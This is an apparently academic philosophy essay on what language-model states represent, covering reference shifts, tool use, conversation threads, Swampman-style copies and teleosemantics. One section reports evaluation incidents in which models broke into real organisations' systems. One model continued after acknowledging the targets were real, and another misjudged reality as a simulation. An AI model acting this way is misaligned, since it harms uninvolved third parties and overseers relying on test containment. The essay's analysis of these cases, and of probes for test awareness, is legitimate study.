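A test and live use can also share a prompt exactly. Suppose a firm asks a model to find a hidden file on a computer called Heron and tells it that the whole exercise is a simulation. In one set-up, Heron is a simulated machine on a sealed network. In the other, someone has connected the network wrongly, and the name leads to a real machine that belongs to a stranger. The prompt $x_0$ is the same, so the activations $g(x_0; w)$ and the model's first command $c$ are the same too. The machine then sends back a reply, $r$ from the simulation or $r'$ from the real computer, which joins the input:

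$$x_1 = (x_0, c, r), \qquad x_1' = (x_0, c, r').$$

On one description, a state has the same content in both set-ups but a different truth value. A state representing that Heron is simulated is true on the sealed network and false on the open one. This description explains how the model could be mistaken on the open network. If the state's content changed with the surroundings so that it always came out true, there would be no mistake.

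The reference may also differ. A state that represents "Heron runs old software" might be about the simulated machine in the test and the stranger's machine in live use, as "water" is about different liquids on Earth and Twin Earth. If both machines run old software, the two states would then both be true, even though they are about different machines.

Or the two runs may have different inputs. Once $r$ and $r'$ differ, the activations differ too, so the runs are no longer duplicates. If the simulation sends the same reply as the real machine, the runs remain duplicates for another step, and only the other two descriptions can apply.

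All three can be correct about one session, because they concern different states and different moments. Before the first reply, it is hard to justify saying that "Heron" refers to different machines in the two set-ups. The model has had no contact with either machine, and whoever wrote the prompt meant the simulated one in both. After fifty replies from the stranger's computer, nearly all the model's information about "Heron" comes from that computer. The name in the prompt may still refer to the machine its author meant, but the states that guide the next command seem to be about the stranger's machine, much as the villagers' "Turnip" came to refer to the man who supplied most of what they knew. That change took decades in the village, but here it can happen within one context window while the weights stay fixed.

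### What the models took their targets to be

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how three of its Claude models reached the systems of real organisations during tests. Anthropic began reviewing its records after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. It found that a model had gained access to an outside organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs. The models' task was to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The prompt described the test as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

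In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and treated it as the intended target. In all four runs, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it didn't stop. In two of them, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

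Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its planned action would be wrong if it was on the real internet, but then decided that it was in a simulation. It decided this partly because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for its connections, though they were genuine, and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. It mistook later activity by outside computers for a scripted part of the exercise, and its actions affected 15 real systems.

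An unreleased research model also treated the machines it reached as simulated for most of its run. It later noticed that a system it had entered was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the system was real, and stopped.

Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) relies on Anthropic's description of the breaches, and Anthropic warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The company used the models' written reasoning to infer what they thought their targets were, but such reasoning is an imperfect guide to their internal states. In its tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model showed significant awareness of being evaluated but did not always state it.

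Taken at face value, the Mythos 5 run best fits "same content, different truth value". The replies differed from what a sealed network would have sent, so the activations must have differed too. But the model took the differences in the replies as further evidence of a simulation, so it did not change its false conclusion.

The Opus 4.7 runs look more like a case of changed reference. The fictional company shared its name with a real one, which led the model to the real company's systems. The model knew enough about their weaknesses to get in, which would be hard to explain if its states had still been about the fictional company. So the model could be right about how a system worked while being wrong about whether the system was simulated or belonged in the exercise.

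### Being tested and being in a simulation

All three models were being tested, so a state that represented "somebody is evaluating me" would have been correct throughout. A state that represented "these machines are simulated" would have been false whenever it was about the real systems. Opus 4.7 seems to have distinguished the two in the runs where it decided that a real company was part of the exercise.

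In most of the usual training examples for a probe, the prompts labelled as tests are also the ones in which nothing real is at stake. A direction fitted on these examples could therefore represent either that the model is being tested or that nothing real is at stake. This is an instance of the disjunction problem, and it matters in practice because a developer may want a model to ignore being graded but not the effects of its actions on strangers.

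Researchers could investigate this by adapting Devbunova's design to vary independently whether the prompt mentions a grader and whether it makes clear that the model's actions have real effects. They could use harmless tasks, such as booking a room for colleagues who have agreed to take part. A direction for being graded should vary with the mention of a grader, and a direction for simulation should vary with whether the actions have real effects, each regardless of the other factor.

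Even a probe that passed this test would have been a poor warning system in the Mythos 5 run. If the model's internal states matched its written reasoning, the probe would have correctly shown that the model represented its situation as simulated. Anthropic's proposals accordingly include checking every route to the internet before a test begins and watching the logs while it runs.

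## A model given tools, memory or a robot body

A language model by itself only produces text, so the models' commands in these incidents reached real computers only because other software carried them out. Suppose an assistant's system prompt explains how to save a note, and a user types "Remind me to ring Mira on Tuesday". The model replies with the string `save_note("Ring Mira on Tuesday")`. In one deployment, a developer enters the same system prompt and message in a plain chat window, which only displays the string. In the other, a program looks for strings of this form and executes them. The input is the same in both, so the activations and the string are the same.

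### One command, two chains of effects

The two causal chains have the same steps inside the model. The words "Mira" and "Tuesday" produce activations, self-attention moves information from them to later positions, and the last layers make "save" probable, then each of the tokens that follow. The chains differ after the closing bracket. In the chat window, the developer reads the string on a screen. In the working assistant, the program extracts the words between the quotation marks and writes them to a disk. On Tuesday another program reads the file, the user's phone buzzes, and she calls Mira.

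If a researcher steered the state for "Tuesday" towards "Wednesday", both deployments would print "Wednesday", but only one would make somebody ring Mira a day late. So the state has the same causal role inside the model in both deployments, but a different one in the whole system.

Functional-role theorists disagree about whether a state's relations to things outside the system help determine its content. Ned Block distinguished short-armed roles, which stop at a system's inputs and outputs, from long-armed roles, which extend to the things it perceives and acts on. Gilbert Harman defended a long-armed theory. Other philosophers use the short-armed role to explain how someone reasons and her relations to outside things to explain what she refers to. If the system is the model, the state for "Tuesday" has the same content in both deployments on a short-armed theory, but might not on a long-armed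 one. If the system is the whole assistant, including the program and the disk, writing the file is an internal step, so even a short-armed theorist should accept that the roles differ.

Relations among a system's own states may fully determine what a few words mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest this for "and" and "or", and call such relations relational grounding. Cojocariu describes relational grounding as inferential or distributional relations to other linguistic representations. These relations can't determine who "Mira" refers to. An assistant that can dial Mira's number has a connection to her that the same model in a chat window lacks.

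A long-armed theory can't count every actual effect, though. If the state's content depended on what it actually brought about, then when the disk was full and the program wrote nothing, the state would lose the content we needed to explain the failure. The theorist can appeal to the effects that the state normally has, but even those may be a poor guide to content. A written request has the same content in a drawer as in the post, but posting it changes what philosophers call its force, because the writer has now made the request. Connecting the program seems to change the model's string in a similar way, by turning it into an order that the program carries out. That change is important, but it gives us little reason to think that the state for "Tuesday" now represents something else.

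### When the result comes back

The activations begin to differ where the text does. Suppose the prompt has 400 tokens and the command has 12. The activations at these 412 positions are the same in both deployments. The assistant's program then adds "Saved as note 17", while the developer in the chat window types "Looks right". The inputs differ from position 413 onwards, and so do the activations. The activations at the first 412 positions don't change.

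The two runs would match again if the developer saved the note himself and entered "Saved as note 17" in the format the program uses. The model's states respond to the returned text, and whether a person or a program wrote it is part of the surroundings.

Other additions take effect at different points:

| Addition | What joins the input | Where the activations begin to differ |
|---|---|---|
| A search that the model requests | The search results | After the model's query |
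| Retrieval by the surrounding software | Documents that match the user's question | Before the first word of the reply |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier conversations | Wherever the notes appear, often near the start of a new conversation |

Stored memory complicates the case of Turnip. The nickname passed from a man who had left his village to a stranger, as the stranger became the main source of what people associated with it. Suppose the village chatbot now saves a note after every conversation, and its software adds the notes to each new prompt. After a year it has hundreds of notes about the stranger, while the weights still contain only what the old letters said about the man who left. That man is still the main source for the weights, but the stranger is probably the main source for the weights and notes together.

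Counting the notes as part of the chatbot has a precedent. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook could be part of a forgetful man's memory if he always carried it and trusted its contents. The chatbot's software consults its notes at least as reliably as the man consults his notebook.

### A language model in a robot

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that attaching a language model to a robot gives the model any new reference. They discuss SayCan, a 2022 robot project in which a language model breaks a request for an apple into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple", and other software turns the steps into movements. The robot's successes and failures do not train the language model, so the model's internal states are not selected for helping the robot handle apples. The model's word "apple" may already refer to apples, but the robot does not contribute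 to that reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider the examples in SayCan's prompt, because they think a prompt can sometimes give a model a temporary function that concerns the world. It can do so only if the task in the prompt requires accuracy about how things are. SayCan's examples turn requests into goals, which have the opposite "direction of fit". A statement succeeds if it matches the world, whereas a goal succeeds if the world changes to match it. They leave open whether goals could supply another kind of standard, but that standard would come from the prompt, not the body.

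The contrast they draw is with vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that these models learn from images, language, readings of the robot's own bodily position, recorded actions and descriptions of tasks. In the simplest training of this kind, called imitation learning, people record a robot doing a task correctly, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

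$$\sum_t \lVert f(o_t, q;\, w) - m_t \rVert^2.$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera and joint-sensor readings at moment $t$, $q$ is the instruction, $m_t$ is the recorded movement and $f$ is the movement that the network outputs. Suppose the instruction is to pick up a cup, and the recorded gripper moved 3 cm to the left. An output of 1 cm to the left adds $(3-1)^2 = 4$ to the total, while an output of 2.5 cm adds 0.25. If the cup had been somewhere else, the recorded movement would have been different, so a state that carries information about the cup's position helps to reduce the total, and training tends to preserve that information. In SayCan, the position of the apple did not affect the language model's training.

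Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training preserves some states in these newer models because those states help choose actions that bring about a particular result in the world. This may overstate what pure imitation does, since the training formula compares the model's movements with the recorded ones and doesn't measure whether the cup ended up in the gripper. Success affects training because people kept the recordings in which the robot succeeded, much as truth affects fine-tuning through raters' judgements.

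The link is more direct in a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, which Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe. An agent explored a virtual room and received the name of each object it looked at, for example "This is a dax". The researchers then moved everything around and told the agent to pick up a dax. They rewarded it for picking up the right object, so its training depended on the outcome and not on how closely it copied somebody's movements.

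### Whether present contact is enough

One could object that a system doesn't need the right history if it is in contact with the apple now. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak asks why they didn't consider senses and a body coupled in a loop with the world, which reacts to what the system does, as even the simplest bug has. On the strongest version of this view, such a loop is enough to make a state about the apple, however the state arose.

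SayCan, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe it, fails even this test. Its language model receives only the request and outputs the steps, so its activations would be the same if somebody had replaced the apple with a pear. But suppose engineers add a program that processes images from the robot's camera and writes "apple on the left of the table" into the prompt. The weights are still frozen, but some of the model's states now vary with the position of this particular apple and help the robot reach it. A theorist who explains content by present use would say that these states represent where the apple is.

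This view is right that no training could have selected a state for tracking this apple, which may have grown after the training ended. But suppose the camera program reports a red ball as an apple. The model's states then vary with apples and red balls alike, so if present contact alone determines what those states represent, nothing makes the report an error. A frog's visual system has the job of detecting flies because of its history, and the fly in front of it determines which fly it is detecting. The robot seems to work the same way. Training sets the standard for being right about apples, and the loop determines which apple the model is tracking. So Coelho Mollo and Millière can be correct that a body doesn't give the model new kinds of thing to refer to, although a loop that returns results can still give it new particular things.

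Kryszak also compares language models with the simple controllers that keep an oven at a set temperature. People tune these controllers until they work too, so he finds it unclear why tuning should give content to a language model's states and not to a controller's. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller's states have very simple content. They say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding anything.

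### What has the content

Whether SayCan's "apple" refers to the apple on the table may depend on whether we treat it as the language model's word or the robot's. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) recommends keeping in mind how language models and the larger systems that contain them work. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the trained model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. They suggest that different components may get their contents from different histories and roles.

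The reminder assistant shows why that is attractive. Its weights store general knowledge, such as the fact that Tuesday follows Monday, a single run contains a state for the day this user asked for, and the file contains the reminder. Another state in the run may mark a noun as plural, and we wouldn't want to attribute a belief about grammar to the friendly character the user thinks she is talking to. But none of these components is obviously the one that *believes* the user should ring Mira on Tuesday.

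### Conversation threads

Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* proposes that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. People write to him about an entity that seems to have emerged from their long exchanges with a chatbot, which he calls "Aura". He considers what Aura could be, and Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) goes through the options. Aura can't be the model in the abstract, because a set of numbers doesn't compute anything until hardware runs it. It can't be a particular piece of hardware either, since one machine serves many users and a conversation can move between machines. The company can also switch models mid-conversation, which doesn't seem to destroy Aura, and this counts against Aura being one continuing copy of the model that several machines run in turn.

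That leaves what Chalmers calls a thread, a series of steps in which each is the successor of the one before. After a machine produces a reply, the software sends the conversation so far to whichever machine will produce the next one, and this makes the second step the successor of the first. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* retells Chalmers's argument that a thread is similar to an online shopping cart. Many machines maintain the cart, but it is a real virtual object and keeps its contents as we shop.

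Chalmers is cautious about Aura's mental life. He says a system has a "quasi-belief" if we can interpret its behaviour as though it had the belief, and he leaves open whether it really does. He admits that this standard is easy to meet, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map also has quasi-beliefs about the flat. Congdon objects that the notion therefore fails to capture what distinguishes a language model from a 1960s chatbot.

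Jonathan Birch denies that any entity persists across a chatbot's replies. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes his comparison with a medical practice in which patients see a different doctor each time. Detailed transcripts would not make the next doctor the same person as the last, and Birch thinks a chatbot's replies may likewise come from Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, with only a text to connect them. The essay replies that, on Derek Parfit's view, overlapping psychological links are what matters, whatever causes them. It adds that the comparison would be fair only if the second doctor had the same brain and the same history of experience as the first.

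The mathematics of the transformer supports that answer. A second machine with the same weights and the complete text computes the same activations for all the earlier positions, apart from rounding, whereas a doctor can't recover her predecessor's brain states from his notes. The machines' locations, which Birch points to, therefore make no difference to what the model's states represent. His comparison works better if the company switches to a different model halfway through, because the new model computes different activations from the old text.

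Congdon objects that threads are less unified than they look. Some models send each token through different sets of weights, and he expects that one could alternate between two companies' models from token to token and still get a coherent reply. He concludes that if threads exist, each is at most one token long. But Chalmers defines a thread by whether the conversation is passed on from step to step, and he already allows that Aura can survive a change of model, so frequent changes shouldn't matter in principle. A harder case for him seems to be a user who copies a conversation into two windows and continues it differently in each. Both continuations follow the same step, so there are two threads with a shared beginning, and it is unclear whether the user was talking to one entity or two before she made the copy.

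### Characters with minds

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) makes the bolder claim that the characters in these conversations plausibly have beliefs, desires and intentions. Keeling and Street rely on Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism, which they do not try to prove. According to Dennett, a system has mental states if attributing them lets us predict its behaviour efficiently, accurately and robustly, when a complete physical description would be too long to use.

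They begin with a case in which this seems to prove too much. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, with Roberta as the Ruthless Queen and Callum as Cadenza the Bard. Callum predicts the Queen's next move from her desire to keep order at court. But the Queen has no mind of her own, because Roberta's beliefs and her wish to keep the game going predict the same moves. They also predict what will happen if Callum interrupts to say that she has broken the rules. Giving the two characters minds of their own would explain nothing that the players' minds don't already explain.

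Keeling and Street argue that the language model can't play the part for a chatbot's character that Roberta plays for the Queen, because several copies or even different models may produce one character, and trained models show no unified psychology outside dialogues. They also deny that the user supplies the character's mind in the way Chuck supplies Wilson's in the film *Cast Away*, where Wilson is a volleyball he befriends on a desert island. If Chuck's brother joined him and each predicted Wilson's behaviour separately, there would be no reason to expect their predictions to agree, since nothing the ball did would correct them. But a chatbot's character can refuse a request that two observers both expected it to grant, and both would then have to revise their view of it.

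On their account, the character exists in the conversation, so it can survive a change of model. They compare it to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that one man after another takes over. If a user scolds the character for condescension and it apologises at once the next time it is condescending, the later behaviour depends on the earlier event in the right way, whichever machine produces it.

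Keeling and Street accept that a character the weights could produce, but that no conversation has brought out, is only a potential mind. They also accept that the prompt "You are a pirate" may produce a character with so little detail that attributing beliefs to it adds nothing to the instruction. In their view, a character can change gradually and remain the same one, but a prompt that abruptly changes its personality may replace it with another. They also accept that none of this shows that characters are conscious.

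The most obvious objection is to the starting point, that being interpretable in this way is enough for belief. Chalmers, in a passage Congdon quotes, says most philosophers think it isn't, which is why he settles for quasi-beliefs. One of the arguments against a mind in the model also looks weak. If a character can persist through many copies of a model, the number of copies can't show that the model itself lacks a mind. Keeling and Street then have to rely on the evidence that models behave incoherently outside dialogues.

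Congdon prefers to think of a model as a simulator that predicts what a given character would write. A request to play a villain can instantly reverse the model's apparent beliefs, and he doubts that something so easily reversed is a psychological state. Keeling and Street could reply that the villain is a new character with its own beliefs. But that seems to imply that a user who types "play a villain" and later "now stop" has replaced one mind with another and then perhaps brought back the first, when it would be simpler to say that one system followed two instructions.

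A commenter on pauldfr's blog takes a position between these. He suspects that people talk of role play because they mistakenly look for a single set of beliefs to attribute to the whole model. He proposes attributing beliefs to individual agents instead, roughly one for each conversation. This fits the chakra conversation, in which a "factual" direction seemed to change with the role being played. The belief in chakras would belong to the agent in that conversation, so no belief of Gemma's need have changed.

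### The same weights and a different bearer

Whether content stays the same across deployments thus depends on what has the content. The table compares the reminder assistant first with the chat window, then with the same assistant after its owner has replaced the model mid-conversation.

| Bearer | Assistant and chat window, with the same weights and prompt | Assistant before and after a change of weights |
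|---|---|---|
| The weights | The same | Different |
| One run | Two runs, exactly alike until a result returns | Different runs with different activations |
| The conversation thread | Two threads that begin alike | The same thread |
| The character | Two characters that begin alike | The same, if the new model can keep it up |
| The system with its tools | Two different systems from the start | The same system with a new part |

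If content belongs to the whole system, identical activations don't guarantee identical content, even on a theory that makes all content narrow (fixed by what is inside the system). An assistant that can write to a disk differs internally from a chat window that can't. The theorist may still conclude that "Tuesday" represents Tuesday in both, but she needs more than the fact that the weights and the input are the same.

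Changing the weights causes the opposite problem. After the switch, the user asks when she should ring Mira, and the assistant answers "Tuesday", so she has good reason to say that it still remembers. But the engineer who found the direction for "Tuesday" in the old model can't assume that it means anything in the new one, and has to search again.

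## A copy with no training history, and the comparison with brains

When an owner replaces an assistant's model, the assistant keeps its history but loses its weights. A system could also have the right weights without the history. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about the equivalent case of a person with the right physical makeup but no history.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him, called Swampman. Davidson's friends and family would notice no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the resemblance is a coincidence, because no god or machine copied Swampman from Davidson.

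Swampman's parts have no etiological functions, because neither selection nor learning kept them for what they do. On standard teleosemantic theories, his brain states therefore have no content. These theories imply that he isn't thinking about home when he says he is glad to be home, which many people find impossible to believe.

### A file that matches by accident

Suppose a faulty disk fills with random bits that happen to match every weight of a trained model. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, the chance of this is one in $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, so nobody will ever come across such a file. But because activations depend only on the prompt and the weights, $a = g(x; w)$, running the file would produce the same activations as the trained model for every prompt, and every probe and steering experiment would give the same result.

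An ordinary downloaded copy wasn't trained either, since training adjusted only the original. Ruth Millikan's theory explains why the download still differs from the random bits. In her 1984 book, she counts one thing as a reproduction of another if a causal process gives it some of the other's features, so that the copy would have differed if the original had. If training had left a weight at 0.3 instead of 0.2, the download would contain 0.3, but the random bits would have been the same whatever happened in training. A newborn's heart has the function of pumping from its first beat because of what earlier hearts did, and a downloaded file inherits its functions in a similar way.

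A reproduction doesn't have to match the original exactly. Rounding the weights to 4 bits changes nearly every number, but the result is still a reproduction because its numbers depend on the original's. The accidental file's numbers don't depend on the original's, so it isn't a reproduction, even though they all match.

Copying a file also passes on more than biological reproduction does. A child inherits the function of her heart through her mother's genes, but not what her mother learned about uranium. A downloaded copy contains everything that training put into the weights. Millikan's condition is the same for what evolution shaped and what learning shaped, so on her account the copy can inherit learned functions too. That seems right, since the copy's weights have their values because of how those values performed in training.

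The accidental file's sentences are a separate matter. If it printed "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" when the prompt didn't mention Peano, no chain of uses would connect the name to him, and the sentence would be like the one that ants traced in the sand. But if a customer asked it "Is Atlas down?", its reply could be about her product because it would repeat her word.

One might expect a theory that appeals only to information to treat the two files alike. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, defines a state's carrying information about a condition by a difference in probability:

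$$P(\text{condition} \mid \text{state}) \neq P(\text{condition}).$$

He adds that the correlation must have a lawful basis, so that old cases are a guide to new ones. In his example, someone learns that a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria, and so avoids leaves of that colour. The leaves happen to be poisonous, but for an unrelated reason, so she is right about them by accident.

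The accidental file is in her position for some contents but not others. The program's operations make a state that responds to a plural noun depend lawfully on the prompt. But a state in the file that is active for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and inactive for "Paris is the capital of Spain" matches the world by luck. In the trained model, facts about capitals influenced the texts, and the texts influenced the weights. So even on an informational theory, the accidental file may represent its prompt but not which statements about capitals are true.

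### Accepting that the duplicate has no content

Karen Neander argued that our intuitions about Swampman mislead us. Everything in nature that looks intricately organised for a purpose is the product of some design process, including natural selection, so we assume the same of Swampman. She and Millikan also compared the intuition that he has thoughts to the idea, natural in 1700, that there could be water without H₂O, and held that both are false.

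David Papineau defends teleosemantics without denying that Swampman would have thoughts. He takes the theory to describe what thoughts are in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. Some critics answer that similar cases do exist. Machine learning provides a partial one. Frozen layers of random weights have helped networks classify photographs, even though training selected only the layers around them.

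It is easier to accept that the file lacks content than that Swampman does. Part of the resistance to denying Swampman content comes from consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Many philosophers think that if Davidson was having a sensation of red, his duplicate would have one too. It would then seem to Swampman that something was red, which sounds like a state with content. This argument doesn't apply to the file unless language models are conscious. Shea limits his theory to simpler, unconscious processes, and he allows that a swamp human's conscious thoughts might have content from the start.

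An engineer could predict the next token as well from a state in the accidental file as from its counterpart in the trained model, but she doesn't need to attribute content to either state to do so. She can work from the activations alone. She would need content to explain why the model's answers about capitals are right. For the trained model, part of the explanation is that training kept states that tracked the facts. The accidental file's answers can't be explained this way because the file has no training history.

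### Content that builds up through use

Shea agrees that a chance duplicate starts without content, but thinks it can soon acquire some. He compares two machines that have assembled themselves by accident. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, while Misser reliably reaches a little too far, so the objects glance off its hand. Nothing about Misser makes catching its task, so we have no basis for saying that it is failing, even if it looks that way. If a random fault made Catcher behave like Misser, we couldn't say whether it was now failing to catch objects or succeeding at deflecting them.

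A short history would change that. Shea also imagines a robot, assembled by chance, that runs along a workbench and stops where there happens to be a power source. Once it has recharged there a few times, it is still operating partly because it stops at that spot. If noise then disrupts its calculations and it stops somewhere else, it has made a mistake, which we can explain by saying that one of its states misrepresented where it was.

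The accidental file has fewer ways to build up such a history, because its weights don't change as people use it. But Shea also recognises functions that come from helping a system persist, and functions that people give to a thing when they use it. In one of his examples, someone uses a glow-worm as a switch to turn on the heating at dusk. A firm that found the file and used it to answer questions could give it a task on the first day. If the firm then kept the file because its answers were good, the file would also have persisted because of what it did, although the firm would be the one preserving it.

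The content the file acquired this way might differ from the trained model's. Suppose training selected a state in the original for tracking which statements are true, and a polling firm uses the accidental file to predict what people believe. After a year, the corresponding states could have different contents even though the two files contain the same numbers.

Landau and Keren favour Shea's account for artificial systems because learning and design can supply functions without evolution. They present Swampman as a problem for language models in general, since no language model evolved. But a trained model has a history, so it raises Swampman's problem only for theories that count only evolutionary history.

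### Doing without history

Other philosophers make functions depend much less on the past. According to Bence Nanay, a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival, reproduction and helping relatives. Swampman's heart could have a function in Nanay's sense at once, because it would keep him alive. A file has neither fitness nor an organism's goals, so these theories need a substitute for them. The obvious candidate is what people use the file for, which leads back to deployment functions.

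Shea's objection to forward-looking theories is that nearly any effect would be helpful in some circumstances, and that without history we can't say which circumstances count. For a deployed model, the deployer's purpose can settle which ones count, but relying on it brings back the problem of deployers and users who want different things.

A functional-role theory that considers only what happens inside the system needs no history at all. The table compares the verdicts.

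| What determines content | Downloaded copy | Accidental file before anyone uses it | Accidental file in a firm's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection and copying (Millikan) | Same as the original | None | None from training; its users' intentions might supply some |
| Functions that can build up (Shea) | Same as the original | None | Depends on its new task |
| Present use alone | Depends on the deployment | None | Depends on the deployment |
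| Role inside the system | Same as the original | Same as the original | Same as the original |

Philosophers developed most of these theories for animals and people. Whether the conclusions apply to real models depends on whether training differs from life in the features the theories rely on.

### Gradient steps and natural selection

Training measures a model's error on some examples with a number called the loss, $L$, and moves each weight in the direction that reduces it:

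$$w' = w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has one weight and its loss is $(w-3)^2$. At $w = 1$ the loss is 4 and the slope is −4, so a step with $\eta = 0.1$ takes the weight to 1.4, where the loss is 2.56. Evolution would proceed differently. It might produce variants at 0.8 and 1.2, with losses of 4.84 and 3.24, and more copies of the second would survive.

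Goldstein and Levinstein say the crucial difference is that mutation is random, but they doubt that this matters to teleosemantics. They argue that in both cases a process of optimisation gives a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it. They seem right about randomness, since hearts would still be for pumping even if mutations had always tended to improve them.

The lack of rivals in training is more of a problem. In the example, 0.8 arose during evolution and was lost, whereas training calculated a slope and never tested 0.8. Justin Garson has argued that selection should include processes in which some things outlast others without reproducing, as some connections in a brain do. Training fits this broader definition better, since it tends to leave a weight alone when changing it would increase the loss. Reinforcement learning is even closer to ordinary selection,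 because the model produces several answers and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones.

The program calculated the slope from real examples, and the result caused the weight to change, so the calculation is part of the weight's history. This is true even though a slope describes what a small change *would* do, which a critic could liken to the forward-looking functions that Shea rejects.

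The comparison with brains does not refute teleosemantics if the theory counts learning as a source of functions. A definition of function based on genes and the fitness of ancestors, like the one Neander gave for physiology in 1991, excludes functions acquired through training. It also excludes functions a person acquires by learning, so it cannot fully explain human content.

### Weights that stop learning

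People keep learning after they leave school, but a released model's weights usually stay fixed. This difference matters most to Shea's theory, in which feedback can keep adding new functions, and to slow switching, in which new experience gradually changes what a word refers to. A model with fixed weights might seem able to represent only what training prepared it for.

Millikan's theory answers this by allowing a new state to derive its function from the mechanisms that produce it. Natural selection gave octopuses mechanisms whose function is camouflage. On an unfamiliar seabed, these may produce a pattern that no octopus has ever had, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus on that particular seabed. Similarly, training could give some of a model's attention heads the function of tracking whatever the prompt introduces. A vector for a product that first appeared this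 morning would then have the function of tracking that product, without any change to the weights.

This is also a reason to think that the vector for "Atlas" represents the payroll software at one firm and the ship tracker at the other. Two octopuses on different seabeds could have the same pattern, and the function of each pattern would be to hide its owner where it was. The reason applies to the vector itself as well as to the sentence the bot prints. However, it holds only if training selected the mechanism because it tracks the things that names stand for. If training selected it only because it keeps track of the names, the vectors would have the same function at both firms. The next word is the same under either description, so predicting it can't show which one is correct.

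Teleosemantic theories can therefore explain new contents in a model that has stopped learning, if an existing mechanism produces them. On these theories, the model could gain a wholly new kind of function only if somebody trained it further or gave it a new use.

### Many conversations at once

A brain is in one body, in one place, but the same weights may be running in thousands of conversations at once. This is a problem for theories that explain content by present contact with things, because the weights have no single set of surroundings. Those theories can still apply if they attribute content to a run or a deployment.

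For teleosemantics, a species is a better comparison than a single brain. Thousands of frogs have the same kind of fly detector, and some live in laboratories where researchers feed them pellets. The laboratory frogs' detectors still get their function from those of earlier frogs. On this view, the number of simultaneous users doesn't affect what a model's states represent.

One signal can still have two contents when two users rely on it. In an example Shea takes from Ulrich Stegmann, a chicken that sees a predator makes a call. The call warns other chickens and also lets the predator know that the chicken has spotted it and could escape. Both audiences gain from avoiding a pointless chase. Similarly, brains send a copy of a motor command to perceptual systems. The signal means roughly "move" to the muscles and "I am moving" to perceptual systems.

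In these cases, both uses plausibly helped the signal persist. A quiz publisher and a polling firm that start using a finished model haven't yet helped any model or state persist. So the example of the chicken's call supports giving one state two contents only if the later uses affect which models or states survive.

Exact copying has no counterpart in brains either. It matters most to theories of narrow content, because it makes the duplicates in their thought experiments real. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever ask whether two copies of a network count as duplicates if one runs on a more powerful computer. If both computers do the same arithmetic, the faster one only reaches the same activations sooner, so it is hard to see why the contents would differ. Their other example, a system that regularly consults a database, is harder, because we must first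 decide whether the database is part of the thing that has the content. Both cases are compatible with narrow theories, but those theories need a boundary around the system, which skin and skull seem to provide for people.

### A world known through text

A language model learns mostly from human writing, whereas a frog sees flies directly. This difference raises a problem first for causal theories, which explain what a state represents by its causal connections to the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a causal chain can run through what people write, and that a state can represent something that never causes it. For example, a fall in air pressure moves a barometer and also brings on a storm, so the barometer can represent the coming storm even though the storm didn't move it.

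Goldstein and Levinstein are less certain about a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. A clever octopus taps the cable between two islands and learns to imitate the people who send messages along it. One of these people then invents a catapult and describes it. Goldstein and Levinstein think the octopus carries information about the catapult, because it can predict what people will say about it, so learning from text can satisfy an informational theory. They don't know whether the octopus has internal states whose structure matches the catapult's, as a structural theory requires, or whether any process selected such states, as a teleosemantic theory requires.

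Text is a bigger problem for Neander's later theory of perception, on which a perceptual state represents what its system was selected for responding to. The frog's visual system was selected for responding to light because this let it respond to small, dark, moving things, so its state represents those things rather than the light. Pre-training seems to reverse this order. A model may keep track of what a text describes, but training rewards this only because it helps the model predict tokens. If we extend Neander's theory from perception to language models, pre-trained states may represent features of the text. Fine-tuning by raters who check the facts could support contents about the world.

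Selection can be unclear in biology too. Neander described antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen. This let them move to higher ground and find better pasture, which improved their health and their chances of breeding. The change persisted because of this whole chain of effects, so it is hard to say which link is the haemoglobin's function. A state in a language model may likewise have persisted because it made an answer more probable, because raters agreed with the answer, and because the answer was true. In both cases, teleosemantics needs a way to choose among the links.

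### Purposes that come from other people

People choose what to train a model on, what to reward and what to use it for. This can matter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because some philosophers want a theory of function to explain how content arises in a world that begins without any. They can't appeal to people's intentions, which already have content. A theory that relies on the aims of trainers or deployers may therefore explain what a model represents, but not where content originally comes from.

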